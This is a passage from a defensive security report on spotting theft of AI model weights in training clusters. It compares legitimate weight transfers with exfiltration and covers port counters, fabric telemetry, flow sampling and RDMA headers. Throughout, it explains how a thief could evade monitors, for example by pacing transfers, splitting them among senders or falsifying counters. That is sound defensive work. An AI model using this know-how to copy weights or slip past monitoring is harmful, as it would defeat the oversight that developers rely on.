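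### Refreshing the inference servers during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts, has made weight copies a routine part of training. One group of machines runs the current model to produce attempts, called rollouts, and another group trains on the results. After each training step, the weights on the rollout machines are out of date and the machines need a new copy.

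Weight deliveries move a lot of data. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sends about 260 GB of 16-bit weights to six inference engines after every step. This takes 15–18 seconds, of which the network transfer takes only about 0.7 seconds per receiving machine. The rest is spent gathering, converting and loading the weights. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) explains that many systems move more data than they need to because their software can't work out which receiver needs which part of the model, so it has to send a full copy to every rollout worker. The paper also reports that accelerators in one production workload were idle for up to 27% of the running time while they waited for weights. If the example cluster fed 32 inference copies of its model, each refresh would deliver at least 64 TB.

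Some of these systems gather the weights in one place, as a thief would. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes the common method, in which one training accelerator collects the complete weights and then sends them to one accelerator in each inference group. The inference servers also receive far more data over the fabric than they send back. This imbalance is a useful sign of theft during ordinary training, but a monitor that looked for it would raise a false alarm at every weight refresh.

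*fabric-lib* instead has each training accelerator write its share directly into the memory of the inference accelerators. It moved the weights of trillion-parameter models from 256 training accelerators to 128 inference accelerators in 1.3 seconds. The transfers are one-sided RDMA writes, so the receiving machines' software takes no part in them and logs nothing. The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) also sends weights directly between accelerators, without passing through main memory or remote storage, so no storage log could record the copy. *fabric-lib* does produce one record that would be very useful to a defender, a schedule of which accelerator will send which parameters to which receiver. Its controller computes this schedule in advance and keeps it for the whole job, so a weight transfer between any other pair would be suspicious.

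Many newer systems send only the weights that have changed. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured six open-weight models during reinforcement learning and found that only 0.6–1.2% of the stored values changed per step, because rounding to 16 bits cancels most of the updates. *ROSE* (2026) found that more than 95% of the values stayed the same. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives an average delta (the set of changes between two versions) of 20.3 GiB for a 1,024 GiB checkpoint, or 1.98%. Fireworks AI sells this kind of service, but its figure is close to the academic measurements.

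Deltas make a full copy easier to notice. If each delta is 2% of the model's size, refreshing one copy of the 2 TB example model would take 40 GB, so a full copy would be 50 times the normal transfer. A thief also can't run a model from deltas alone, because each one applies only to the version before it. The full copy that starts a chain of deltas therefore needs the most protection. These systems still send some full copies. Over 50 steps, Fireworks AI reduced its traffic between regions by about 94%, which is the reduction that sending two full copies and 48 deltas of this size would give.

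### Deliveries to other sites and partners

The copies described so far stay inside the weight boundary, at least if the rollout machines are in the same facility, but other deliveries have to cross it.

Cursor's training of Composer 2, a model of 1.04 trillion parameters, is probably the closest published match to a theft in progress. Fireworks AI ran the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every training step, each training process uploaded its part of the delta to a shared bucket (a container for files in cloud storage) on Amazon's S3. The upload could use all of the training cluster's outbound bandwidth. Each inference cluster then downloaded the delta and rebuilt the new weights, without a direct connection to the training cluster. Someone monitoring the gateway without knowing about this arrangement would have recorded every training server sending bursts of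 weight data at full speed to storage on the internet.

The deltas were a "handful of gigabytes" each, well below the average that Fireworks AI gives for its own example. If the example cluster delivered a 40 GB delta every ten minutes, it would send out about 5.8 TB a day, and a theft of 2 TB would add about a third to that. With 5 GB deltas, the legitimate total would be 0.7 TB a day, and the same theft would almost quadruple it.

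The shared bucket has become a standard design. Fireworks AI's documentation page *Weight sync* describes a bucket where the trainer uploads new weights and the serving machines watch for them. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* and *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describe similar designs. The weakness for defenders is that the upload and the download are separate events, and only the upload is visible at the developer's gateway. If the bucket's permissions are wrong, a thief can download the model from it without touching the training cluster, and only the bucket's access log will show the download.

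Copying a full checkpoint between regions can be slow. Jiang, Li and colleagues sent a 247 GB checkpoint between two regions of Amazon's cloud through object storage in 750 seconds, or about 2.6 Gb/s. A one-trillion-parameter checkpoint took 87.5 minutes. A thief copying a model that large over a similar path would give the defender more than an hour to respond, compared with seconds or minutes on the fastest links. That delay isn't guaranteed, because speed depends on the path and the software. The slowness of full copies is the main reason developers send deltas, which travel quickly even on modest connections. In *AuroraRL* (2026), a 202 MB delta for an 8-billion-parameter model took 4.7 seconds to travel from the United States to Canada over a single connection.

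The number of copies that cross the boundary depends on the delivery software. If every inference group fetches the weights for itself, one update produces many identical crossings. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system in which one inference group in a second data centre fetches the weights from the training data centre, and the other groups there copy them from that group. NVIDIA describes a similar loading tool, with which ten groups that want the 806 GiB DeepSeek-V4 Pro model download it only once for the whole cluster. With either system, a defender would expect exactly one crossing per version and site, and a second would need an explanation.

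Releases to cloud partners are much rarer but normally involve the complete model. After a developer delivers a model to Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies, AWS copies it into a separate deployment account in each region where Bedrock is available. The developer has no access to these accounts, so its own records should show one approved delivery, and AWS should hold all records of the later copies.

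Training across several sites produces the least familiar traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) builds on a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps before the sites combine the differences between their weights. If the example model synchronised every 100 steps of 10 seconds, with 2 bytes per parameter, a site would have to send 2 TB about every 17 minutes, or 16 Gb/s on average. A variant called Streaming DiLoCo lowers the peaks by splitting the model into fragments and exchanging them at different times. Model data then leaves the building in a steady, moderate flow, which would look much the same as a paced transfer (a theft spread over a long time). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a trial with a model of 12 billion parameters in four US regions, connected by links of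 2–5 Gb/s. That model is small by frontier standards, but the trial shows that multi-site training doesn't need exceptional links.

### The legitimate copies beside a theft

The volumes below are for the example model.

| Transfer | Volume | Direction | Destination | Trigger | Where the record should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart read | 14 TB or more | Storage to accelerators | The job's servers and their replacements | Fault or planned restart | Scheduler |
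| Format conversion | 2–14 TB, read and written again | Storage to servers and back | Conversion job | New number of accelerators or new training stage | Scheduler and checkpoint log |
| Evaluation | 2 TB | Storage to inference servers, sometimes in another region | Machines reserved for the test | New checkpoint | Reservation log |
| Refresh in reinforcement learning | 2 TB per inference copy, or about 40 GB as a delta | Trainers to inference servers | Rollout machines | Each training step | Training controller's log |
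| Copy to a region or partner | 2 TB, then about 40 GB per delta | Out across the weight boundary | Partner's account or shared bucket | Release or training step | Release approval and bucket's access log |
| Multi-site training | Up to 2 TB per synchronisation | Out and in across the weight boundary | The other training sites | Fixed number of steps | Job settings and training log |
| Theft | 2 TB, or less for a smaller version | Out across the weight boundary | A machine or account that the thief can reach | No approved event | None, or an entry that gives a false purpose |

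These deliveries are harder to distinguish from theft than collectives are, even though collectives move far more data. A thief who hid a transfer among collectives would have to bring in a machine from outside the job, whereas deliveries are expected to involve new machines. A delivery also carries the same bytes as a theft, so inspecting the content can't distinguish them, and a delivery to a partner even goes in the same direction. Defenders have to check the destination and whether someone authorised the transfer.

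Network traffic only partly shows where a copy of the weights is going, and it doesn't show whether the transfer was authorised. Many customers of a cloud storage service share the same network addresses, so an upload to the developer's own bucket and one to a stranger's can look alike to a monitor that can't decrypt the traffic. An employee who is allowed to deliver weights to a partner could also start a second delivery for a bad reason, and each stage would look normal.

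Legitimate deliveries come from a limited number of systems, and each should have a logged cause, so a developer could list them and investigate everything else, provided the list is complete. This is more realistic for deliveries than for the countless flows of ordinary company traffic, and computers can easily check 190 loads a day. But engineers design delivery systems mostly for speed, and some of the fastest designs leave no trace in storage or on the receiving machine, which makes a complete list harder to keep. A developer could also stop network deliveries across the boundary and move full models on physical media, but then it couldn't do what Cursor did and refresh rollout machines on another continent after every step.

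The existing logs are a reasonable start. ByteDance's checkpoint software records the duration and size of each operation, along with the file path, the training step and the worker responsible. Its engineers wanted these details to find slow machines, but a security team could use them too. A thief who reads the files with another program would leave no entry in that log, so the storage system has to keep its own. Neither log records whether a copy was approved. Encryption keys can provide that record if the stored weights are useless without them. When AWS copies a customer's custom model, it uses the customer's key under a temporary permission that expires automatically once the copy is finished. A developer with a similar system would have a dated permission for every approved copy, and a copy made without one would be unreadable.

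## Port counters and fabric-manager telemetry: totals without identities

Every switch port and network card keeps port counters, which are running totals of the bytes and packets it has sent and received. Operators already read them to find congestion and failing cables, so they are the easiest evidence for a security team to get. They also include RDMA transfers, which the host's software doesn't log individually. But each counter adds up everything that passes through its port. In the example cluster, gradient traffic adds more than 500 TB a day to the total at a single accelerator's port, and a theft would add 2 TB. Whether the defender notices depends on which port the 2 TB pass through and what the total is compared with.

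### What a port counter records

An InfiniBand port counts data in units of four bytes. The manual for UFM (Unified Fabric Manager), NVIDIA's management software for InfiniBand networks, defines the transmit counter as the total sent, in these units, across all of the port's virtual lanes (separate queues that share one cable). The count includes packet headers, so stealing 2 TB of weights would add slightly more than 2 TB to the total. The count excludes the small link packets that neighbouring ports exchange to control the flow of data.

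The unit is easy to get wrong because the same manual labels this counter "in bytes". UFM also has an extended field that, according to NVIDIA, gives the actual number of bytes that passed through the port in each sample period. A team that overlooked the factor of four would record a 2 TB theft as 500 GB. The simplest safeguard is to send a file of known size and check how much the reading rises.

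A counter that is too small causes worse errors. The Linux tool perfquery reads a basic and an extended set of InfiniBand counters, both in four-byte units, according to its manual page, *perfquery(8)*. The basic set has only 32 bits for each data total, so the most it can record is

$$2^{32} \times 4\ \text{bytes} \approx 17.2\ \text{GB}$$

A 400 Gb/s port running at full speed fills a 32-bit data counter in 0.34 seconds. In 30 seconds it sends 1,500 GB, 87 times the counter's capacity. Some counters restart from zero when full, while others stay at their maximum, like the symbol-error counter in ManualsLib's switch manual *Operations and Administration*. Either way, a 32-bit data total is useless on such a port if software reads it only every 30 seconds. A 64-bit total in the same units would take about 47 years to fill.

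Ethernet ports normally count single bytes, also with 32-bit and 64-bit counters. At 400 Gb/s, the 32-bit counter fills in less than a tenth of a second and the 64-bit counter in about 12 years. Old monitoring scripts may still read the 32-bit counter, so it is worth checking which one they use before relying on their results.

A single reading gives only the total since the last reset, so monitoring software polls the counter, reading it at regular intervals and subtracting each value from the next. By default, NVIDIA's UFM polls about 30 counters per port every 30 seconds, covering bandwidth, congestion and errors. It saves a history only every five minutes, and it reads a second set of about 120 counters at that slower rate. Slower polling loses the timing of a transfer but not its volume. A 2 TB transfer adds 2 TB to a five-minute reading whether it took 40 seconds or four minutes.

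Resetting a port counter discards its running total. perfquery can set a counter to zero after reading it, which helps a technician test a repaired cable, but a thief with the same access could use it to erase part of the record. The collecting software should raise an alert whenever a 64-bit total falls, and an administrator should then be able to identify the repair or restart that caused it.

### What a fabric manager adds

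UFM labels each reading with a device and a port number, and a defender needs a map of the network to interpret them. Providing that map is one of the main jobs of a fabric manager, the software that configures a cluster's switches and collects their measurements. On InfiniBand, a component called the subnet manager finds the switches and network cards, gives them addresses and sets the routes between them. With this map, a defender can look up whether a port leads to an accelerator, a storage server or another switch, and which ports a transfer between two machines would cross. NVIDIA also lists integration with the job schedulers Slurm and IBM Spectrum LSF, which should help an operator identify which job was using a port when its total jumped.

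UFM's congestion data come mainly from a counter called XmitWait, which measures how long a port had data to send but couldn't send it. A fast theft that competed with training for a port would raise it, but so would a faulty cable or a badly placed job. XmitWait can therefore support a suspicion but is weak evidence by itself.

NVIDIA's equivalent for Ethernet is NetQ. Software agents on every monitored switch and server send measurements to a central server at regular intervals and report events immediately. According to NVIDIA, NetQ raises alarms based on fixed thresholds, events and anomaly detection. An operator can also look up the network's state at an earlier time, including the paths between two devices.

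In one of NVIDIA's examples, a NetQ rule sends an alert when any interface on a certain switch transmits more than 20,000 bytes per second. An accelerator's port would exceed that in every training step. But the same limit would be very strict on a port that should carry almost no traffic, because a thief who stayed below it would need more than three years to send 2 TB.

The NVLink switches inside a rack have their own management software, with names easily confused with those of InfiniBand's. NVIDIA's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation* describes a controller that runs a "Subnet Manager" and a "Global Fabric Manager" for the GB200 generation of racks, but these manage the NVLink network. In *Can I install and activate Subnet Manager on NVOS with Q3400-RA XDR*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a reply tells a customer with a new InfiniBand switch that the switch's operating system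 supports the fabric manager for NVLink, but that managing the InfiniBand network still requires UFM or a dedicated server.

Telemetry for the two networks also differs. NVIDIA's *NVLink Management Software (NMX + NetQ)* shows sample measurements from a system of 492 accelerators, including counts of ports (15,552), healthy accelerators (491) and switches with missing links, but no traffic volume. Other parts of the software may supply byte totals, since one component exists to collect telemetry. An operator who assumes that "fabric telemetry" covers every link could still have no totals for the fastest links in the cluster.

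### Maintenance tools with security labels

Most of these functions exist to keep training fast. Juniper's *Telemetry and Monitoring*, a guide for AI clusters, recommends collecting counters and congestion data to monitor performance and system health. In a typical case, which NVIDIA describes for its Spectrum-X Ethernet equipment, a language-model job kept losing bandwidth. Telemetry showed that network cards were resending packets and that the errors came from one port on a spine switch (a switch that connects other switches). Bandwidth recovered once the operators disabled the port.

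UFM Cyber-AI is the product most clearly labeled as a security tool. NVIDIA sells it as an addition to UFM for preventive maintenance and cybersecurity. At launch, NVIDIA intended it to send alerts when intruders hijacked a system for purposes such as cryptocurrency mining, according to DBTA's *NVIDIA Releases NVIDIA Mellanox UFM Cyber AI Platform*. In a blog post, NVIDIA claimed that the software detects suspicious increases or decreases in traffic and immediately notifies the administrator. The post mentions cryptocurrency mining detection only as something customers could build after a planned integration with another product.

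The manuals describe something closer to a maintenance tool. In version 2.10.3, from March 2025, NVIDIA still documented alerts for the whole network. The software compared each hour's statistics with those of the previous month and raised an alert if they differed by more than a set threshold, 20% by default. In the example cluster, 20% of an hour's traffic is about 73,000 TB, or nearly 37,000 copies of the weights. A threshold low enough to detect one copy would trigger an alert for almost every hour of normal work.

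The manual for version 2.16.1 no longer lists these alerts and describes only a view of the cluster's links, a detector of abnormal links and a predictor of link failures. The manual for version 2.14.1 still had a chapter called "Suspicious Behavior" for programmers retrieving alerts automatically. In its detailed example, XmitWait is 2,735% above average, and the software recommends resetting ports and checking cables.

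Arista, which makes Ethernet switches, comes closer to claiming that it can detect a theft. Arista's *AI Networking* says that the company's CloudVision software spots unusual outbound connections, unexpected services and odd timing. The post gives no trial or detection rate, and most of it is about lost training time. It reports that one large customer's network produced about 15,000 events a day, and a security alert would have to stand out from those.

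A defender can still use the measurements for purposes the vendors didn't intend. The tests below need only the byte totals, a map of the network and some knowledge of which jobs are running.

### Comparing a port with its peers

Cyber-AI compares a link mainly with its own past. One baseline is the average of the previous week, and another is the same hour on the same weekday over the past month. The anomaly score is the distance from a baseline, measured in standard deviations or average errors. This method suits cables, which wear out gradually, better than training ports, where traffic changes when the scheduler assigns a new job and has little to do with traffic at the same hour in past weeks.

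Other ports in the same job make a better comparison. An accelerator in the example and its 255 counterparts in the other copies of the model should each receive about 187 GB of gradients every 30 seconds, from three steps of 62.3 GB. If the job slows down, their totals fall together.

Suppose a thief gathers 2 TB through one of these ports as fast as possible while training continues. Training uses about an eighth of the port's capacity, leaving enough for the transfer to finish in roughly 46 seconds. At least one 30-second reading would exceed 1.1 TB, six times what the port's peers received, so a simple rule would detect the transfer immediately.

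A slower transfer is harder to spot in a single reading. Steps don't last exactly 10 seconds, so a polling interval can include one burst of gradient traffic too many or too few, an error of up to 62 GB. If the thief spread the 2 TB evenly over an hour, each reading would rise by only 17 GB. Over the whole hour, however, the theft would add 9% to the port's intake, while an extra burst would add only 0.3%. It therefore makes sense to run the same comparison over several lengths of time.

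The senders are much harder to spot. If the 64 accelerators that hold one copy of the model each send their 31.25 GB to the thief's machine, each one's 30-second reading rises from 187 GB to at most 218 GB, which is within the error of a single burst.

The ports between switches are also poor places to look, because they mix the traffic of many machines. Juniper's Apstra software reports the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) of traffic rates across spine switches as part of an overview of how heavily the fabric is used. The same statistic could show which port in a group has an unusual traffic rate, and a security team should apply it to the ports that connect to machines.

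Peer comparison works only if the peers do the same work. In a mixture-of-experts model, a defender should compare each accelerator only with those that hold the same expert in other copies of the model. The scheduler can supply the list of machines in a job, but the training software has to supply each accelerator's position. A fixed limit is better for login servers and data-preparation machines, because they have no such peers and should not be receiving 2 TB over the back-end fabric.

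### Checking that traffic balances

Port counters record sent and received traffic separately, so a defender can check whether a machine receives about as much as it sends, as it should in most collectives. In the example, the difference at a training port should stay close to zero, even when the job speeds up or slows down. A thief who gathered the weights over an hour would add 17 GB to that difference in every 30-second reading.

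This test can detect smaller transfers than peer comparison can. If the software reads the two totals together, a burst at the edge of a polling interval affects both directions at once, so most of the 62 GB error cancels out. Restarts and other legitimate one-way transfers would still raise false alarms unless the monitor checked them against the scheduler's records.

The monitor should do the subtraction separately for each network. Suppose a server receives 2 TB over the back-end fabric and sends it out through its front-end port. If the monitor adds up all the server's ports, 2 TB came in and 2 TB went out, so nothing looks wrong. Counted separately, the server received 2 TB too much on the back-end port and sent 2 TB too much on the front-end port. Juniper's Apstra has a report that compares traffic on server-facing ports with traffic on fabric-facing ports, but it combines the sent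 and received rates, and checking the balance requires separate figures.

A defender can also check the traffic totals for a whole zone, such as all the training servers and the fabric between them. Training data and code enter the zone, and checkpoints leave it. If the example job saved its 14 TB checkpoint every 2.2 hours, about 153 TB would leave in a day, and a theft of 2 TB would add 1.3%. That increase may be noticeable, because checkpoints from the same job hardly change in size. The theft would be much easier to notice if it happened between saves.

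Totals across a zone's ports can be wrong if the counters are read at different times. If software read all the "sent" counters just before a gradient exchange and all the "received" counters just after it, the two sums could differ by a whole step's traffic (1,020 TB). NetQ timestamps polled data when the agent captures it, using the clock of the switch or server. Synchronised clocks help, but it is safer to calculate the difference between the two directions at each port first and then add the differences.

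### Watching the ports to storage and gateways

Far fewer ports lead to storage or out of the cluster, and their normal traffic is smaller and less frequent. If the example's storage network were as quiet between saves as the one in *From Detection to Recovery*, a 2 TB read by one machine would be visible in two or three readings at the storage ports. But on a platform that runs dozens of evaluations a day, reads of this size are routine, and the defender can use the totals only to identify which reads need a matching entry in the logs.

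At a gateway, counters are more decisive, but the polling interval determines how much is gone before the first warning.

| Speed of the gateway link | Time to send 2 TB | Most that can leave before the first 30-second reading | Most that can leave before the first five-minute reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 40 seconds | 1,500 GB | All 2 TB |
| 100 Gb/s | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 375 GB | All 2 TB |
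| 10 Gb/s | 27 minutes | 37.5 GB | 375 GB |
| 1 Gb/s | 4 hours 27 minutes | 3.75 GB | 37.5 GB |

With a five-minute history, the defender would have evidence to investigate a theft over either of the two faster links, but no chance to stop it. Even with 30-second polling, an automatic response on a 400 Gb/s link could come after three quarters of the weights had left. Gateways usually run on Ethernet, so the operator would need to set a short polling interval in the Ethernet system as well as in UFM.

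Legitimate deliveries complicate detection. Suppose the example developer sends a 40 GB delta to another site every ten minutes over a 100 Gb/s gateway. One or two readings in every 20 would then contain the delivery, and the others would be close to zero. A theft at full speed would produce at least four consecutive readings of 375 GB, which no delivery would. A theft at 1 Gb/s would add only 3.75 GB to each reading, less than a tenth of one delta. But over the theft's nearly four and a half hours, about 3.1 TB would leave instead of the expected 1.1 TB.

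So a gateway needs at least two rules, one for the latest reading and one for the total over hours or days. The list of ports must also be complete, including slow management ports and any backup link installed for emergencies.

### Filling the gaps in the totals

A port total doesn't record the sender, receiver or purpose of the traffic. If the port faces a server, a defender can identify that server from the network map, but not the machine at the other end. On a quiet network, the defender can sometimes infer the pair if one port's "sent" total and another port's "received" total both rise by 2 TB over the same few readings. On a busy fabric, thousands of totals rise at once, so matching them is guesswork. The remedy is to keep flow records, which list both endpoints, and to check the purpose against the scheduler and the approval log. Putting each job in its own partition also helps.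 InfiniBand marks packets with a partition key, and machines in different partitions can't normally exchange data, so fewer machines could be at the other end.

Averaging hides how traffic varies over time. A reading of 187 GB could come from three short bursts or from a steady 6.2 GB per second, which would be strange in a training job. Arista's AI Analyzer records traffic every 100 microseconds, according to Tech Field Day, a series of presentations by technology vendors. A 400 Gb/s port can carry at most 5 MB in that time, so individual bursts become visible. Measurements this fine would be excessive for all 16,384 ports all day, but they could help an investigator examine a port that a coarser test had flagged. NVIDIA's switch software can also record the flows that take up the most space in a port's buffers, but this would probably miss a moderate transfer that never caused a queue.

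Keeping the 30-second readings instead of five-minute ones takes very little storage. NVIDIA's manual lists 100 MB of data per hour for 1,000 servers with eight ports each. The example cluster has 2,048 such servers, so 30 days of readings would take up about 150 GB, less than a tenth of the size of the weights.

Some transfers never cross a port that the operator counts. Two servers on the same switch can exchange data without using any spine switch, so the operator has to read the ports that face machines. If all 64 accelerators with one copy of the model were in the same rack, a thief could gather the weights over NVLink without adding to the back-end fabric's byte totals. To see that transfer, the operator needs byte totals from the NVLink switches or the accelerators themselves. Without those, the defender has to catch the weights when they leave the rack through some other port.

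NetQ's agents run on the switches they monitor and use the switches' clocks, so an intruder who controlled a switch could falsify both the totals and the times. NetQ checks for missing messages and sends notifications about the state of its agents, but an agent that sends plausible false numbers would pass such a check. An intruder could also attack the central manager. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2024) describes a flaw in UFM Enterprise and Cyber-AI that could let an attacker gain higher privileges and tamper with data by sending a malformed request to the management interface. NVIDIA released an update, but an operator should still keep that interface on a separate management network.

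A defender can detect many false readings because every cable has a counter at each end. The count of data sent by a switch port should match the count received by the server's network card, apart from damaged packets and small differences in timing. If an intruder subtracted 2 TB from the switch port's count, it would no longer match the card's. The switch's own totals would also show 2 TB more entering than leaving. To hide that, the intruder would have to lower the count on an incoming port as well, which would then not match the count at the next switch along the route. Keeping all the counts consistent therefore requires control of every device on the path, including the machines at both ends.

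An intruder who controls the fabric manager could avoid all this by rewriting the readings after they arrive. That is a good reason for a second collector, run by different administrators, to read the same counters directly from the switches and network cards and store them where the fabric manager can't change them.

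## Sampled and mirrored flows: who sent what to whom

A port counter can record the size of a 2 TB transfer but not its source or destination. Every packet's header contains both, so a defender can recover them by copying packets, or just their first bytes, as they pass through a switch. Copying all of a training cluster's traffic would need a second network about as large as the first. But a sample using roughly a millionth of that capacity is enough to record the endpoints and approximate size of any transfer as large as the weights.

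### Five ways to observe packets

A flow record is a short summary of an exchange of packets between two machines. The switch groups packets with the same addresses, protocol and port numbers, then reports when the group started, how long it lasted and how many bytes it contained. The usual formats are NetFlow, from Cisco, and IPFIX, the internet standard that followed it. Records take up little space, but the switch must keep a table of open flows and update it for every packet. At 800 Gb/s a port passes about 25 million packets per second, according to *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), which describes the network of OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters. Fast switches therefore often build flow records from a sample of packets.

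Ordinary flow records also contain little about RDMA, because RoCE (RDMA over Ethernet) sends everything to UDP port 4791. *Export of RoCEv2 Base Transport Header (BTH) Information* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposed IPFIX fields for the type of operation and the connection it belongs to. It warned that reading these fields could slow the exporting device and suggested limiting the sampling rate or using special hardware. That version of the draft expired on 31 August 2026. In April, Arista announced RoCE-aware flow records, also built from samples, for its own switches.

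A switch can sample packets without keeping a table of flows. With sFlow, the most common sampling protocol, it picks packets at random and sends the first 128 bytes of each to a collector, along with the packet's entry and exit ports. According to Motadata, which sells monitoring software, the switch sends samples immediately without aggregating them, so sampling suits hardware that can't export full flow records. At 1 packet in 32,768, a switch with 64 ports of 800 Gb/s would produce up to 49,000 samples per second, or about 50 Mb/s. Support is less certain on InfiniBand. *sFlow InfiniBand Structures* (Almog and Phaal, 2013) provides a draft format for InfiniBand samples, but an operator should check whether a given switch can produce them.

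Port mirroring copies every packet on a chosen port, or every packet that matches a rule, to a separate machine. A variant called ERSPAN wraps the copies so they can cross the network to a distant server. The switch needs as much spare output capacity as the traffic it copies, unless it shortens the copies.

An optical tap is a splitter that diverts some of the light in a fibre to a second receiver. It captures everything on the link and doesn't depend on the switch's software, so an intruder who controls the switch can't alter the copy. Each tapped link needs its own receivers, and a fully loaded 800 Gb/s link delivers 100 GB per second in each direction.

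In-band telemetry puts measurements into the packets, usually to control congestion. It adds little traffic, but the network cards or switches have to support it. A presentation from SNIA (2025), a storage industry association, lists one such method for Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard for AI networks. The clusters of Araujo and colleagues use MRC, an extension of RoCE that sends the packets of one connection over many paths. The receiver's acknowledgements in MRC include congestion data such as the total number of bytes received, according to *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026). A defender who sampled two acknowledgements from one connection might therefore be able to calculate how much data it had carried in between.

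Some network cards can also read RDMA headers in hardware, as the design in *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) does.

### What the RDMA headers contain

An RDMA connection links two queue pairs, one on each network card. A queue pair is a set of send and receive queues, and it has a number that identifies it on that card. Debian's *IB(3)*, the manual page for a packet decoder, lists the header fields that the InfiniBand specification defines. RoCE uses the same transport fields inside ordinary internet packets.

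| Field | Which packets have it | What a defender can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Source and destination addresses | All | Which two network cards exchanged data |
| Partition key | All | Which partition of the network the packet belongs to |
| Operation code | All | Whether it is part of a read, a write or a send |
| Destination queue pair | All | Which connection on the receiving card |
| Source queue pair | Datagrams only | Which queue pair sent it |
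| Packet sequence number | All | How many packets passed between two samples |
| Memory address, remote key and length | First packet of a read or write request | How many bytes the request covers, and where in memory |

The operation code helps establish which machine started a transfer, because the machine that holds the data starts a write and the machine that receives it starts a read. If a login server was reading from training accelerators, an investigator should examine the login server first. If the accelerators were writing to the login server, someone may have control of the training machines.

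The declared length covers only one request. At Meta's typical message size of 512 KB, a 2 TB theft would consist of about 3.8 million requests, and a defender would have to add up their lengths. In a write, only the first packet of each message has a length field, which would be one data packet in 128. A thief can also choose the message size.

The sequence number is more useful for measuring volume. It has 24 bits, so it repeats after 16.8 million packets, or about 69 GB in 4,096-byte packets. At a sampling rate of 1 in 32,768, a busy connection yields one sample per 134 MB on average, far more often than the number repeats. Subtracting the sequence numbers of successive samples would therefore give a nearly exact packet count, though this is inferred from the header format, not from a published test.

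Queue-pair numbers are hard to interpret without a record of the program that created them. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) matched the queue pairs in flow telemetry with an application's logs from NCCL, NVIDIA's collective-communication library, and broke down the traffic volume by queue pair. The demonstration used only eight machines, but on a larger cluster the same matching could reveal a connection that no authorised job had logged.

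In MRC, by contrast, every data packet carries the memory address and remote key. MRC supports only writes, and its packets use their own range of operation codes and don't work with ordinary RoCE connections, so an RDMA read would be suspicious by itself on a fabric that runs only MRC.

A flow collector built for ordinary RoCE could misread MRC traffic badly. An MRC sender spreads packets over many paths, typically 128 to 256, by varying the UDP source port from packet to packet, so a conventional flow table would split one connection into many small flows. In the clusters of Araujo and colleagues, the outer destination address describes the route through the switches, and the real destination is in an inner address header. The collector has to read the inner header, then group packets by address and queue pair.

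The two address headers also take up space in the sample. Together with the Ethernet, UDP and base RDMA headers, they fill 114 of the usual 128 bytes. The remaining 14 bytes are too few for the memory address, key and length, which take up 16 bytes in ordinary RoCE. Some switches can take longer samples (a Nokia manual gives a maximum of 512 bytes for one platform), but these also contain more of the payload.

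### What encryption hides

RDMA has no built-in encryption, as *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) explains, so on many fabrics a switch can read both headers and payload. Encryption on the host may not prevent this, because RDMA traffic often bypasses TLS and the operating system's IPsec, as Hasan and Inavolu warn in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*.

Encryption in the network hardware does cover RDMA, but how much it hides from a monitor depends on the method.

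| Method | What it protects | What an optical tap can read | What a switch can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Headers and payload | Headers and payload |
| MACsec | One link at a time | Ethernet addresses and packet sizes | Headers and payload |
| IPsec | The path between two endpoints | Outer IP addresses and packet sizes | Outer IP addresses and packet sizes |
| PSP | The path between two endpoints | Headers up to a chosen point | Headers up to a chosen point |
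| Ultra Ethernet's TSS | The path between two endpoints | Routing and load-balancing data | Routing and load-balancing data |

With MACsec, every switch decrypts traffic and re-encrypts it for the next link, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*. Sampling and mirroring on the switch still work, and only the tap loses access. PSP, an open protocol from Google, lets the operator choose where encryption begins. A paper for Netdev, a Linux networking conference, gives the example of leaving everything up to the inner port numbers readable so the network can still monitor individual flows. In RoCE packets, the operation code and queue pair come just after the port numbers, so the operator would have to start encryption at least 12 bytes later to keep those two fields readable. Ultra Ethernet's security layer protects the payload but leaves routing information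 readable, according to the chip designer Rambus.

Encryption used to be too slow for these links, but NVIDIA now advertises network cards that encrypt with IPsec or PSP at up to 800 Gb/s, so defenders can expect to be able to read less of the traffic in future. Payloads are a poor guide to theft anyway, because legitimate deliveries contain the same weights and a thief can encrypt the files before sending them. Addresses and sizes are much more useful, although a shared cloud address can still hide the receiver.

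### The sampling arithmetic

RoCE limits the payload of a packet to 4,096 bytes, according to *Beyond UDP* (2026), a paper on software-defined radio. If a transfer has V bytes, each packet carries s bytes, and the switch samples one packet in R, the expected number of samples is

$$n = \frac{V}{s \times R} = \frac{2 \times 10^{12}}{4{,}096 \times 32{,}768} \approx 14{,}900$$

The 2 TB fill about 490 million packets, and roughly 15,000 of them would reach the collector. Time doesn't appear in the formula. A thief who takes 40 seconds produces about 370 samples per second, and one who takes a month produces about 500 per day, but the expected total is the same. Smaller packets would only increase it. (Evidence from a slow theft is useful only if the defender keeps it long enough, which is a separate problem.)

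Random sampling gives unbiased estimates with a known accuracy, as InMon, which developed sFlow, points out. The error depends on the number of samples. The table gives approximate figures for the complete theft and the shares individual senders might contribute.

| Data sent | Expected samples | Error in estimated volume (95% confidence) | Chance of no sample at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB, the whole model | 14,900 | ±1.6% | Practically zero |
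| 31.25 GB, from one of 64 senders | 233 | ±13% | Practically zero |
| 2 GB, from one of 1,024 senders | 15 | ±51% | Less than one in a million |
| 122 MB, from one of 16,384 senders | 0.9 | Too few to estimate | 40% |

Even in the last case, where many senders would appear in no samples, the machine that gathers the weights would receive the full 2 TB and appear as the destination in about 15,000 samples. Splitting the weights among many receivers would lower each one's count, but the total would stay the same.

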